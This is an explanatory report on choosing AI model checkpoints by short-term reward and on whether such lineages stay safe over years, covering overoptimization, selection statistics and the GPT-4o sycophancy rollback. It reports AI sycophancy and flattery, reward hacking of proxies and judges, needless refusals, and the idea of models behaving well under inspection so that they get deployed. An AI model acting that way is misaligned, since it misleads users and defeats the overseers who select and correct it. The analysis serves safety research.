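# Selecting AI model checkpoints by immediate reward, and whether the chosen models stay safe over years

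## What is selected, by what reward, and what "safe over years" means

Checkpoint selection means choosing which saved version of a machine-learning model to keep, release or build on. A language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of billions of numbers, called parameters, that training adjusts step by step. During training, developers save copies of the full set of parameters. Each copy is called a checkpoint, and developers can run it, test it or train it further. They also make variants of a model by changing the training data or settings. A candidate is any checkpoint or variant that developers could release to users or use as the parent of the next model. Developers usually have many more candidates than they need, so they score them and discard most.

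The scores developers use to choose a checkpoint tend to be available quickly. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of test questions, takes hours to run. A reward model, which is a second model that predicts which of two answers people would prefer, rates replies about as quickly as the candidate can write them. Users press a thumbs-up button within seconds, and they return or stop using the model within days. Immediate reward here means any score available within seconds to weeks of the behaviour it rates. Nearly all such scores are proxies, measurable quantities that stand in for something the developer wants but cannot measure directly. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI describes its offline tests of mathematics, coding and chat as a proxy for how useful a model is to its users. A developer who selects a model by these scores also selects, knowingly or not,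 how it and its descendants will behave for years.

### How selection differs from training

Training and selection both push a score upward, by different means. Write $\theta$ for a model's parameters and $R(\theta)$ for the reward. A training step computes the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the parameters would raise $R$ fastest, and moves a short distance $\eta$ that way:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta \, \nabla R(\theta)$$

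Selection changes no parameters at all. Given $N$ finished candidates and a score $S$, the developer keeps the one with the highest score:

$$\theta^{*} = \arg\max_{i \le N} S(\theta_i)$$

Training is the inner loop, and selection is the outer loop around it. The outer loop can use almost anything as a score, even something with no usable gradient. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took social chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions to raise engagement. The paper treats engagement as impossible to optimise directly because it is not differentiable. (Reinforcement learning can estimate a gradient from a reward that has no formula, but it needs a reward for each reply, and a week of engagement yields roughly one figure per user.) So the team trained reward models to stand in for engagement in the inner loop. In the outer loop,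 they measured engagement itself through seven-day A/B tests, which give random groups of users either the old model or the new one.

Unlike the inner loop, the outer loop can only choose among models that training has already produced. Choosing a model means accepting all of its behaviour, including any that the score did not measure.

### Four places where selection happens

A developer has to decide which checkpoint to keep from a training run. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 75 runs of fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a narrower set of examples. They saved a checkpoint every 25 steps, which gave 10, 11 or 31 candidates per run. The median gap between the best and worst candidates was 3.5 percentage points of accuracy. In the 60 mathematical runs for which they could vary the amount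 of validation data, picking the checkpoint with the best accuracy on about 300 held-back examples beat keeping the last one by only 0.01 points (95% interval −0.33 to +0.35). Picking by validation loss, a common practice, did worse than keeping the last one by 0.70 points. This suggests that a score may fail to find the better checkpoint even when checkpoints differ noticeably, but most of the runs were small and mathematical, so the result may not carry over to large ones.

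Reinforcement learning makes it harder to choose a checkpoint because performance fluctuates during training. *Uncertainty-Guided Checkpoint Selection for Reinforcement Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) warns that checkpoints chosen on training reward can look strong and then do poorly on later tasks. *PragReST* (2026), a paper on teaching models to understand implied meaning, partly addresses this by saving a checkpoint at every step and keeping the one that scores highest on fresh examples. This guards against memorised answers, but the score is still the training reward, so any flaw in the reward affects both training and checkpoint selection.

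A selection rule can include safety items, and *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), the report on a language model built for Tamil, gives a rare published example. Before the pilot runs, the team set a rule that a checkpoint had to hold its level in translation and tool use and also pass probes of how it identified itself and responded to crises. No checkpoint qualified. Those from step 700 to step 1,029 failed on one identity item, in which the model accepted a user's false claim that it had earlier called itself Gemma, a Google model. The team waived the item and made step 700 the finalist, and the released model still has the fault. The fault is small, but the episode shows that a developer may waive a safety criterion when enforcing it would leave nothing to release.

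Developers also compare finished variants by trying them on users. OpenAI gives a candidate that has passed offline tests and safety checks to a small share of users, then looks at thumbs up and down, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Developers can also use public leaderboards such as Chatbot Arena, where visitors put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there in one month before it released Llama 4. Testing many variants and publishing only the best inflates a developer's score, because the top variant's rank is partly luck. Nie and colleagues typically gave each arm of a test 10% of traffic and after a week measured breadth, the average share of periods in which a user engaged at all, and depth, the amount of engagement among those who did.

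The third place where selection happens is in evolving a population of models. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced population-based training, in which many models train side by side and the weaker ones periodically copy the parameters of stronger ones. A developer who derives each season's candidates from the last season's winner is running much the same process more slowly.

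The last place is easy to overlook because the developer selects text there. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes rejection sampling, in which a checkpoint writes several replies to each prompt, a reward model ranks them, and the developer trains on the top ones. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 10 to 30 replies per prompt, usually from the best checkpoint of the previous round, so the winner of one round usually writes training data for the next. Each new version of Meta's social chatbots started from the parameters of Llama 3.1, so the versions appear to have inherited from one another only through this data. Text may also pass on traits that its content doesn't express. Gisler, He and Qiu (2026) found in *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* that training on one model's paraphrases could pass on its liking for an animal the text never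 praised, though *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes such effects to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that uses little compute. A lineage is a candidate and every later model derived from it, through parameters or text.

### Safety as a probability over a period and a scale of use

Calling a model safe says little until someone adds for how long and at what volume. Long-run safety means a low probability of serious harm over a stated number of years and a stated scale of use. To make the claim precise, a developer has to fix what counts as serious harm, the period $T$, the number of uses $n$ within it, and the probability $\delta$ that is still tolerable:

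$$P(\text{at least one serious harm in } n \text{ uses during } T) \le \delta$$

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, show why $n$ belongs in the definition. If query $i$ produces a harmful reply with probability $p_i$, the chance of at least one harmful reply in $n$ queries is

$$1 - \prod_{i=1}^{n} (1 - p_i)$$

which becomes $1-(1-p)^n$ when every query carries the same risk. Suppose one reply in 100 million does serious harm. A test of 10,000 queries has a chance of about 1 in 10,000 of exposing the fault. A service that answers a billion queries a day should expect ten such replies daily. These volumes are realistic: test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, as Jones and colleagues note, while deployed models handle billions a day. The same model could be safe in a pilot and unsafe in a consumer product, with no change in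 its behaviour.

This is rare failure, harm so infrequent that testers would not expect to see it. It is the best-understood way for a tested model to go wrong, because the formula describes it completely. But the formula rests on two assumptions, and long-run safety can fail if either is false.

One assumption is that harm shows in a single reply, so a judge can mark the reply harmful or harmless by reading it. Delayed harm builds up over time or appears only after the developer has recorded the reward. For example, someone might come to rely on a chatbot for company over a year and gradually stop seeing friends. Each reply could be unobjectionable, and every return visit would count in the model's favour. Running a million more test queries would not uncover this harm, because it takes time to develop.

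The formula also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution. A trial with real users brings the two closer, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't address changes over time. One such change is drift, which can occur in the model's behaviour, its reward, or the relation between the reward and what it stands for. The records of Nie and colleagues show a clear case of drift in the reward. A reward model trained on data up to September 2024 picked the reply that annotators preferred in 61% of comparisons from live chats of its own batch. On the October, November and December batches, it did so in only 50 to 51%, which is close to chance, so a candidate it chose in December would have been chosen nearly at random.

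### The claim, in a strong and a weak form

The strong form of the claim examined here is that a developer who keeps releasing the checkpoint with the highest immediate reward will end up with models that are safe over years, without any other checks. The weak form is that selecting this way helps when the developer also uses other checks to catch what the reward score misses.

The case in favour is that selection removes faulty models. Candidates that insult users, refuse ordinary requests or give wrong answers score badly, and developers discard them. If a harmful product is released, it loses users, which lowers the next round of scores. Nie and colleagues observed this kind of correction at Meta. Needless refusals in internal tests rose above 30% in versions 5 and 6 and settled near 20% by version 15; on user traffic they fell from over 20% to under 5%. Version 12's replies won 70.7%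 of the reward model's comparisons on user traffic, an unusually high rate, yet depth of engagement dropped by 2.9% in the user test. Later versions recovered. Held-out tests, whose results have not been used to train or choose the model, add to the pressure against harmful models. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a widely discussed post of December 2025, points out that a model which earns training reward by harmful shortcuts may then fail inspection before release, so bad motives face pressure both during training and afterwards. This evidence mostly supports the weak form of the claim, because Meta's team tracked a dozen measures besides engagement and released only models that had passed safety evaluation and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour), and because the faults that disappeared were ones a person can notice in a single conversation.

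Against the claim stands a simple point about time: a score can reward only what it has time to register. Two candidates that behave alike for the length of a test get the same score, even if one of them does damage in the eighth month. If the damaging trait also pleases users early on, selection prefers it, as when OpenAI released an update of its GPT-4o model in April 2025 that test users had liked and withdrew it within days as too flattering. Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, gives the point a number in a toy model. Simulated models carry "beliefs", each with a test score and a true value, and those that score well reproduce more. If score and value have correlation $\rho$ and follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the share of beliefs that score well and do harm is, before any selection,

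$$\frac{1}{4} - \frac{\arcsin \rho}{2\pi}$$

This gives 25% at $\rho = 0$ and about 10% at $\rho = 0.8$. Selection did not reliably remove them. At zero correlation their share rose to about 35%, and even at 0.8 some could become fixed in the population. Stronger selection mostly made the population reach its end state sooner. The simulation used no real models, so the percentages mean little outside it, but their dependence on $\rho$ reflects the central question in the dispute, which is how closely the score tracks long-run safety among the candidates that actually compete.

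A capable model that wants to be deployed, for whatever reason, has an incentive to behave well when inspected. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* therefore warns that developers who cannot identify such models may end up selecting for them. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up of May 2026, adds that identical behaviour in training can lead to radically different outcomes in deployment. Whether today's models have such motives is disputed, but the argument about time does not depend on them.

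### A running example

A developer might score 20 candidates every quarter, release the best one and derive the next 20 from it. The score would combine benchmarks, a reward model's ratings and a one-week test with users. Over five years, 20 rounds would produce 400 candidates and 20 releases, all of one lineage.

These numbers are close to practice. Twenty candidates is within the range that Chang and colleagues saved per run and fewer than the 27 variants that Meta tested before Llama 4. The quarterly schedule is, if anything, slow. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and Meta released eight versions of its social chatbots between August 2024 and April 2025.

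Each model in the example serves for only three months, so safety over five years depends on the whole lineage of 20 models. If each release has a 1% chance of causing serious harm, and the chances are independent, the chance of at least one such harm over 20 releases is $1 - 0.99^{20}$, or about 18%. To keep the five-year chance to 1%, the developer would need to keep the chance per release to about 0.05%. Assuming independence is optimistic in one respect, because a fault that enters in the third round can pass to all 17 later releases.

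The user tests add up to 140 days, under 8% of the five years, and none follows a user for longer than a week. Complaints come in throughout the quarter, but only after the choice and only about the released model, so the developer never learns how the other 380 candidates would have turned out.

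## How hard a reward selects and what is selected along with it

A developer who releases the highest-scoring of 20 candidate models also gets whatever level of long-run safety that model has. The effect on safety depends mainly on the number of candidates and how closely their scores correlate with long-run safety. A developer who guesses that correlation can use the statistics of ranked samples to estimate roughly how one selection, or twenty in a row, would affect safety.

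### The effect of one choice

Suppose each candidate has a score $s$ and a level of long-run safety $v$, where higher means safer. Put both on a standard scale by subtracting the average over all candidates and dividing by the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread. If the two follow a joint normal distribution with correlation $\rho$, then

$$v = \rho\, s + \sqrt{1-\rho^2}\;\varepsilon$$

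where $\varepsilon$ is the part of safety that has nothing to do with the score. Taking the top scorer of $N$ pushes $s$ up to the largest of $N$ standard normal draws, which averages $m_N$. It leaves $\varepsilon$ at zero on average, so

$$\mathbb{E}[v_{\text{best}}] = \rho \, m_N$$

The multiplier $m_N$ grows slowly with the number of candidates. It is 1.16 for 5 candidates, 1.87 for 20, 2.51 for 100 and 3.24 for 1,000, so a developer who trains 1,000 candidates instead of 20 less than doubles it.

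With 20 candidates and $\rho = 0.8$, the winner is on average 1.5 standard deviations safer than the average candidate, and the chance that it is less safe than average is only about 2%. At $\rho = 0.3$, the gain falls to 0.56 standard deviations and the chance of a less safe than average winner rises to about 28%. At $\rho = -0.2$, the winner is on average 0.37 standard deviations less safe than the average candidate, and about 65% of winners are less safe than average.

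Measurement error alone can hold $\rho$ down. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a score that equals the thing the developer wants, $X$, plus independent noise, $Z$. When both are normal, the winner's true lead is on average only a fraction of its apparent lead:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X) + \mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

This fraction equals $\rho^2$, and it can be small. In the fine-tuning runs of Chang and colleagues, picking a checkpoint by its accuracy on about 300 examples gained almost nothing. The best and worst checkpoints typically differed by 3.5 points, which suggests a standard deviation of about one point, while a test of 300 questions has a standard error of up to 2.9 points. If those errors were independent between checkpoints, measured accuracy would correlate with true accuracy at only about 0.33. Every checkpoint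 answered the same questions, so some of the error cancels and the real correlation is probably higher. If true accuracy correlated with long-run safety at 0.5, and the measured score were related to safety only through true accuracy, the score would correlate with safety at about 0.17. Picking the highest-scoring of 20 checkpoints would then improve safety by an average of 0.3 standard deviations.

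The relevant $\rho$ is also the correlation among the candidates the developer is choosing between. Across every model a developer could train, usefulness and safety are probably positively correlated, because a broken model is bad at both. Once screening has removed the broken models, the correlation among the rest could be much weaker, or negative. A developer who estimates $\rho$ from a wide mix of good and bad models will therefore tend to overestimate it.

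### Twenty choices in a row

In the running example each winner becomes the parent of the next 20 candidates. If the children inherit the parent's level of safety, the next round starts from wherever the last one ended. Suppose also that training produces fresh variation of the same size every quarter and that $\rho$ stays constant. The expected shift after $R$ rounds is then

$$R\,\rho\,m_N$$

in units of the spread among one round's candidates. For 20 rounds of 20 candidates this gives:

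| Correlation $\rho$ | Expected shift in safety | Chance that the last release is less safe than an average first-round candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | +11.2 | under 1% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| −0.05 | −1.9 | about 66% |
| −0.2 | −7.5 | about 95% |

A correlation of −0.2 makes a single choice only slightly worse than a random one, but it makes a decline over the whole lineage almost certain because each model inherits the losses of the one before it. If the developer instead trained all 400 candidates from the same parent and chose once, the same correlation would lower safety by only 0.59 standard deviations. When $\rho$ is positive, inheritance raises safety just as strongly, so over many rounds the sign of $\rho$ matters more than its size.

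The sign of the correlation is hard to establish. An estimate of a weak correlation from $n$ candidates has a standard error of about $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.22 for one round of 20, so a true correlation of −0.2 would be indistinguishable from zero in any single round. Even if somebody could observe the long-run safety of all 400 candidates, the standard error would be 0.05, and a true correlation of −0.05 would still be indistinguishable from zero.

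The table rests on strong assumptions. Later models might inherit only part of a winner's peculiarities, and if they inherited half, the shift would roughly halve. Fresh variation could also run out, which would stop the shift from growing, and $\rho$ can change between releases. Even a shift of 7.5 standard deviations is a small loss if a round's candidates barely differ in safety.

### Why picking from a short list is weak pressure

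A common way to measure how hard a procedure selects is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the distribution of outcomes after selection with the distribution before. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, and its unit, when the logarithm is natural, is the nat (about 1.44 bits). For the best of $N$ the calculation is short. Let $u$ be a candidate's rank on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Before selection $u$ is uniform. The winner's rank has density $N u^{N-1}$, and the average of $\log u$ for a winner is $-1/N$, so

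$$D_{\text{KL}} = \log N + (N-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log N - \frac{N-1}{N}$$

With 20 candidates, this is 2.05 nats. It cannot exceed $\log N$, the information needed to identify one candidate out of $N$, which is 3.0 nats here.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers had long treated as exact, is an upper bound on the true divergence. Their counterexample has two equally likely outcomes, one better than the other. The true divergence stays below $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however many draws the developer takes, while the formula's value grows without limit. The formula is accurate when the same outcome is unlikely to come up twice, which is usually true of long replies and of separately trained checkpoints.

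The divergence also limits how much selection can change safety. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows that a selection rule with a divergence of $K$ nats can raise the average of a normally distributed quantity with standard deviation $\sigma$ by at most $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. For a single choice among 20, $K = 2.05$ and the limit is 2.02 standard deviations, close to the 1.87 that a perfect score would achieve. The same limit applies to decreases, so such a choice can lower average safety by no more than that.

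Wahi (2026) points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that best-of-$N$ returns only what the underlying process has already produced, so its ability to find a rare exploit depends on how often the exploit occurs and on the number of draws. If a fraction $q$ of candidates has some fault, the chance that a round of $N$ includes it follows the same formula as for harmful replies and is at most $Nq$. If one candidate in 1,000 has a fault that always wins the top score, one round of 20 would release it with a probability of about 2%, and twenty rounds would release it at least once with a probability of about 33%.

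Reinforcement learning has no comparable ceiling. In best-of-$N$ sampling, every draw comes from the same starting model, and the divergence from that model grows only with the logarithm of $N$. Gao and colleagues needed 60,000 draws per prompt to reach about 10 nats. In reinforcement learning, each step starts from where the previous step ended, and in their runs without a penalty on divergence, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps. A long lineage of checkpoints also starts each round from the result of the last. Twenty rounds at 2.05 nats each add up to as much as 41 nats. To match that in one round, a developer would have to choose among more than a billion billion candidates.

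Divergence, measured in nats, is a poor guide to danger, however. Gao and colleagues warn against using it to compare methods, since methods use it very differently and some changes to a model raise it without affecting either the score or the quality. Wahi points out that a small change can be enough to reach an exploit close to the starting behaviour. In one production system, changing one prompt raised an automated judge's acceptance rate for explanations from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt included the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system's precision at finding defects had not changed. A checkpoint's history also matters. If twenty candidates have each been through long reinforcement learning against a reward model, they have already been heavily optimised for its score, and choosing among them by that score adds a little more optimisation in the same direction.

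### When more selection makes the result worse

Under the joint normal model with a positive $\rho$, selecting harder always helps, though with shrinking returns, but experiments show that it can fail to help in practice. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured this effect in language models. Human judgements were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its ratings the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 100,000 pairs of replies labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, either by best-of-$n$ sampling or by reinforcement learning.

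The proxy's score kept rising while the gold reward rose at first and then fell. With $d$ for the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d)$$

for best-of-$n$ and

$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

for reinforcement learning, with separate constants for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. The team chose that form on data up to $n = 1{,}000$ and then confirmed it at $n = 60{,}000$, which makes it a real prediction and not just a fit. Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ and so held up longer. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons to train on, a proxy was barely better than chance.

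Normal noise can't explain the fall, because it makes the true gain smaller than the apparent gain but never turns it into a loss. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to replies unlike any in the proxy's training data, for which its score tracks the gold reward less closely. For instance, if longer answers were better throughout the training data, a proxy may keep scoring longer answers higher far past the point where length helps. The value of $\rho$ measured over typical candidates is therefore a poor guide to $\rho$ among the top scorers, which are the ones a developer chooses between.

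They also calculated that the final gold reward would rise by $\beta d \log k$ if a developer divided the same total distance $d$ into $k$ stages and retrained the reward model on fresh feedback before each, provided the constants stayed the same. This is somewhat reassuring for a developer who works in quarterly rounds, but the gain depends on feedback that covers the fault in question, and the retraining does not reduce the loss from plain noise.

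Later work has extended and partly corrected these curves. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, so leaving out a separate reward model does not avoid overoptimization. Researchers disagree on how general the rise and fall is. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), describes it as inevitable for a broad class of methods that select among outputs. Wahi, drawing on the same line of research, lists three other possible shapes: steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. Wahi's position is easier to defend because a simple case proves it. A score that is too high by the same amount for every candidate still ranks them perfectly.

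Some of the decline can also be avoided. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) reproduced the rise and fall in accuracy on GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, as the number of sampled answers grew. Accuracy kept improving with more samples under a correction based on pessimism, the reinforcement learning practice of marking down options whose value is uncertain.

The largest revision concerns data. Aouad and colleagues asked how far a developer can push a reward model trained on $M$ comparisons, and found that the achievable gain grows roughly as

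$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\, K)}$$

where $K$ is again the divergence in nats. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, and picked the best of up to 8,192 replies. The square root of $\log M$ explained 95 to 99% of the variation in the peak gold reward, although with noisy labels and the smallest proxy a plain $\log M$ did equally well. Data therefore buys little: in the theoretical form, 500 times as many comparisons raise the limit by about 40%. They conclude that optimising a reward behaves much like choosing among independent normal draws with imperfect information, which supports the simple formula $\rho\,m_N$ as a first approximation. By this law a choice among 20 checkpoints, at about 2 nats, would run out of candidates long before it ran out of data. The law covers only qualities that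 the comparisons reveal, however. If annotators never see a harm that takes a year to develop, additional comparisons carry no information about it.

The normal approximation is most dangerous when unsafe candidates are rare but score unusually well. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto, 2026) studies systems that filter replies for safety and return the highest-rated reply that passes. If 1% of replies are unsafe but pass the filter and outscore every safe reply, the system returns an unsafe reply about 63% of the time at $N = 100$ and 99% at $N = 500$. Under the same assumptions, a developer with 20 candidates would select an unsafe one about 18% of the time. This can happen even when the filter and the reward model are both very accurate on average, because the outcome depends on the extreme scores.

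None of these experiments chose among checkpoints, and all of them scored replies immediately, for example by another model's rating or by whether a mathematical answer was correct. They therefore provide only indirect evidence about selecting checkpoints and no evidence about harm over years.

### A simulated population of models

Eicher's simulation comes closer to a lineage because it selects whole models, each a set of beliefs, and lets them reproduce. Each test question activates some of a model's beliefs, and the model's fitness is the average test score, or signal, of the activated beliefs. Fitter models leave more copies in the next generation, and a parameter $\beta$ (unrelated to the one in the overoptimisation curves) sets how strongly fitness affects reproduction. True value does not affect it. *Evolution of Alignment and Values*, Eicher's online account of an earlier version,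 gives typical settings of 300 models, each with 50 beliefs drawn from a pool of 3,000, over 100 generations.

Eicher calls a belief deceptive if its signal is positive and its true value negative. The starting share given earlier, $1/4 - \arcsin\rho/(2\pi)$, is the probability that a joint normal draw has those signs. At $\rho = 0.8$, about 10% of all beliefs are deceptive and half have a positive signal, so about 20% of the beliefs that pass the test are harmful. Picking the best of 20 at the same correlation gives a 2% chance of choosing something below average. A pass mark therefore protects much less well than picking the top when the correlation is high and holds at the extremes. At $\rho = 0$, the deceptive share rises from 25% to about 35% because selection removes beliefs with a negative signal and keeps good and harmful ones alike, which moves the share towards one half.

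Without mutation, children are exact copies of their parents, so a hundred generations can do no more than spread one of the 300 original models through the population, a choice that carries at most 5.7 nats of information. Mutation swaps individual beliefs for others from the pool, so each generation has new models to select from. Eicher compared selection with and without mutation in a version with several groups of beliefs. At the strongest selection, fitness ended at 0.96 with mutation and 0.70 without. But with mutation, true value fell slightly as selection grew stronger, from −0.058 at $\beta = 1$ to −0.083 at $\beta = 15$.

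The settings in *Evolution of Alignment and Values* explain most of this, if the final version kept them. Beliefs came from a benign group with an average value of 0.7, a neutral group at 0.1 and a deceptive group at −0.7. The benign and deceptive groups had the same average signal, so the test could not separate them, and there were four deceptive beliefs for every three benign ones. These figures imply an overall correlation between signal and value of about −0.07. Strong selection removes the neutral beliefs, and a mixture of the other two groups in that ratio has an average value of −0.1. The simulation therefore matches the formula for repeated selection, which predicts that a slightly negative correlation and fresh variation will raise the score and slightly lower the value. The fall in value levels off because the pool of beliefs is fixed.

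In one of Eicher's more alarming results, the share of deceptive beliefs rose only slightly, from about 0.30 to 0.318. The rise looks threefold if the starting share is taken to be 0.1, the weight of the deceptive group. But the benign and neutral groups, each with a weight of 0.3, also contain deceptive beliefs, meaning those with a positive signal and a negative value. With the published spreads, these make up about 8% of the benign group, 31% of the neutral group and 91% of the deceptive group, which puts the starting share at about 0.30.

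Eicher then compared several remedies with a baseline that had none. Adding test questions aimed at common deceptive beliefs lowered true value by 0.060 and left fitness about the same. Improving the evaluator, so that the signal tracked true value more closely over time, cut the deceptive share by 0.044 but lowered fitness by 0.101, a loss that a developer under commercial pressure might not accept. Only the combination of new questions, a better evaluator and mutation raised true value (by 0.122) and reduced the deceptive share (by 0.087) without a measurable loss of fitness.

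That result is encouraging for a developer who keeps improving the tests as well as the models, but it follows partly from the simulation's design. The better evaluator works by raising the correlation between signal and value, which assumes that somebody knows how to do this. Eicher did not test the remedies in pairs, so the contribution of each is unclear. The simulation also used no real models. Its beliefs are abstract numbers that add up independently, and none ever causes a disaster that would end its model's lineage.

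## What users' immediate approval leaves out

Selecting checkpoints by score makes successive models safer only if, among the candidates a developer compares, those with higher scores tend to be safer in the long run. To score candidates, developers of consumer chatbots rely heavily on users' thumbs up and down, preferences between two replies, and return visits. Users can judge whether a reply is rude, useless or off the point, but they find it much harder to judge whether a reply they enjoyed was true, or how a year of such replies will affect them. In one well-documented case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because users liked it, and later had to withdraw it.

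### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

To update GPT-4o, developers test many small changes to the training recipe separately, then combine them into one model and evaluate it. According to OpenAI, the April candidate combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial alone. One of them added a reward based on the thumbs up and thumbs down that people give in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that together the changes weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. As well as flattering users, the model endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

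Testing changes one at a time can miss this kind of fault, because each test measures one change on a model that has none of the others. If several changes each weaken a restraint slightly, and the restraint fails only past some point, each change can pass its own test even when all of them together would make the restraint fail.

The combined model generally did well in offline tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block a launch. It had no release test for sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time and the company's published rules for model behaviour discouraged sycophancy. The main evidence against the model came from expert testers, who talk with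 each candidate at length. Some said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI weighed their unease against the favourable test results and launched the model, a decision it later called wrong.

The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and user feedback that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation. On 28 April it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

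The New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose among whole models. It draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, some of them anonymous. Engineers had made many versions of a ChatGPT update and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety. Four employees said that in A/B tests, users preferred the replies of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH off because it was too eager to validate users and keep them talking. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem.

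OpenAI says that its hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, but the employees describe a team that had a channel for discussing it. These accounts could both be true if the discussion never became a formal objection, but outsiders can't check. If the employees are right, the procedure was close to the running example, in which developers screen models on benchmarks and safety and then release the one that users like best. Screening had removed the candidates with obvious faults, and users seem to have preferred the released model to the remaining candidates because it was sycophantic.

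Part of the fault may have been outside the model's parameters. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) notes that an OpenAI model designer blamed a system message with unintended effects. *OpenAI reversed an update that made ChatGPT a suck-up* (Goldman, 2025) reports that a hacker published what he claimed was the original prompt, which told the model to match the user's tone and "vibe". Developers comparing checkpoints therefore have to test each one with the prompt it will be deployed with.

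Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as grounds for blocking a release, based on qualitative judgements if necessary, even when A/B tests looked good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process. Letting such problems block a release is a bigger change than giving testers' opinions more weight, because enough user enthusiasm can outweigh testers' concerns in a weighted total but cannot override a veto. A developer can still waive a veto, as the team behind the Tamil model Agaram did. By the end of July 2025, according to Georgetown Law, OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes and had not arranged independent verification.

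### What public complaints corrected

A developer could reasonably argue from the same episode that user feedback does work, and that the remedy for a bad choice is to reverse it quickly. Within a weekend, the public exposed a fault that had passed offline tests and a user trial. Goldman describes users flooding social media with examples of the model's over-eager tone. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the model told someone who had jokingly proposed a café for soggy cereal that the idea had potential.

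But the feedback that exposed the fault differed in kind from the feedback OpenAI had used to select the model. In the A/B test, people reacted to replies written for them, and OpenAI looked at the averages. After release, people posted replies in public, where others with no stake in the question could judge them. This fault was also unusually easy to spot because it showed in a single reply, affected a great many users, and appeared suddenly enough for people to compare the model with the one they had used the week before.

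The correction was also incomplete. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the version OpenAI restored, a late-March update called GG, was sycophantic too. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had described the last couple of updates that way. The company kept GG because going back to an earlier version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. GG had been the default for about a month without a comparable outcry, which suggests that sycophancy must reach a certain level before it draws public complaint.

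Some of the people most affected by ChatGPT did not complain. In March, Altman and other leaders received puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. These cases have no comparison group and don't establish that ChatGPT caused the crises, but they show that serious trouble can coincide with heavy and apparently satisfied use.

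Users complain about behaviour they dislike, whether or not it is harmful, so complaints can also push a developer away from safety. In August 2025 OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model. It validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking, and a team of psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. Some users said it was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. According to four employees, the head of ChatGPT told staff in October that the safer version was not connecting with users, and the message linked to a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

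Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, warned in Goldman's report that a model told not to be sycophantic might learn to avoid sycophancy only where it would be obvious. Selecting models by complaints could have the same effect. If every candidate flatters users to some degree, the ones selected will be those whose flattery doesn't prompt anyone to post about it.

### What users rate highly and what they regret

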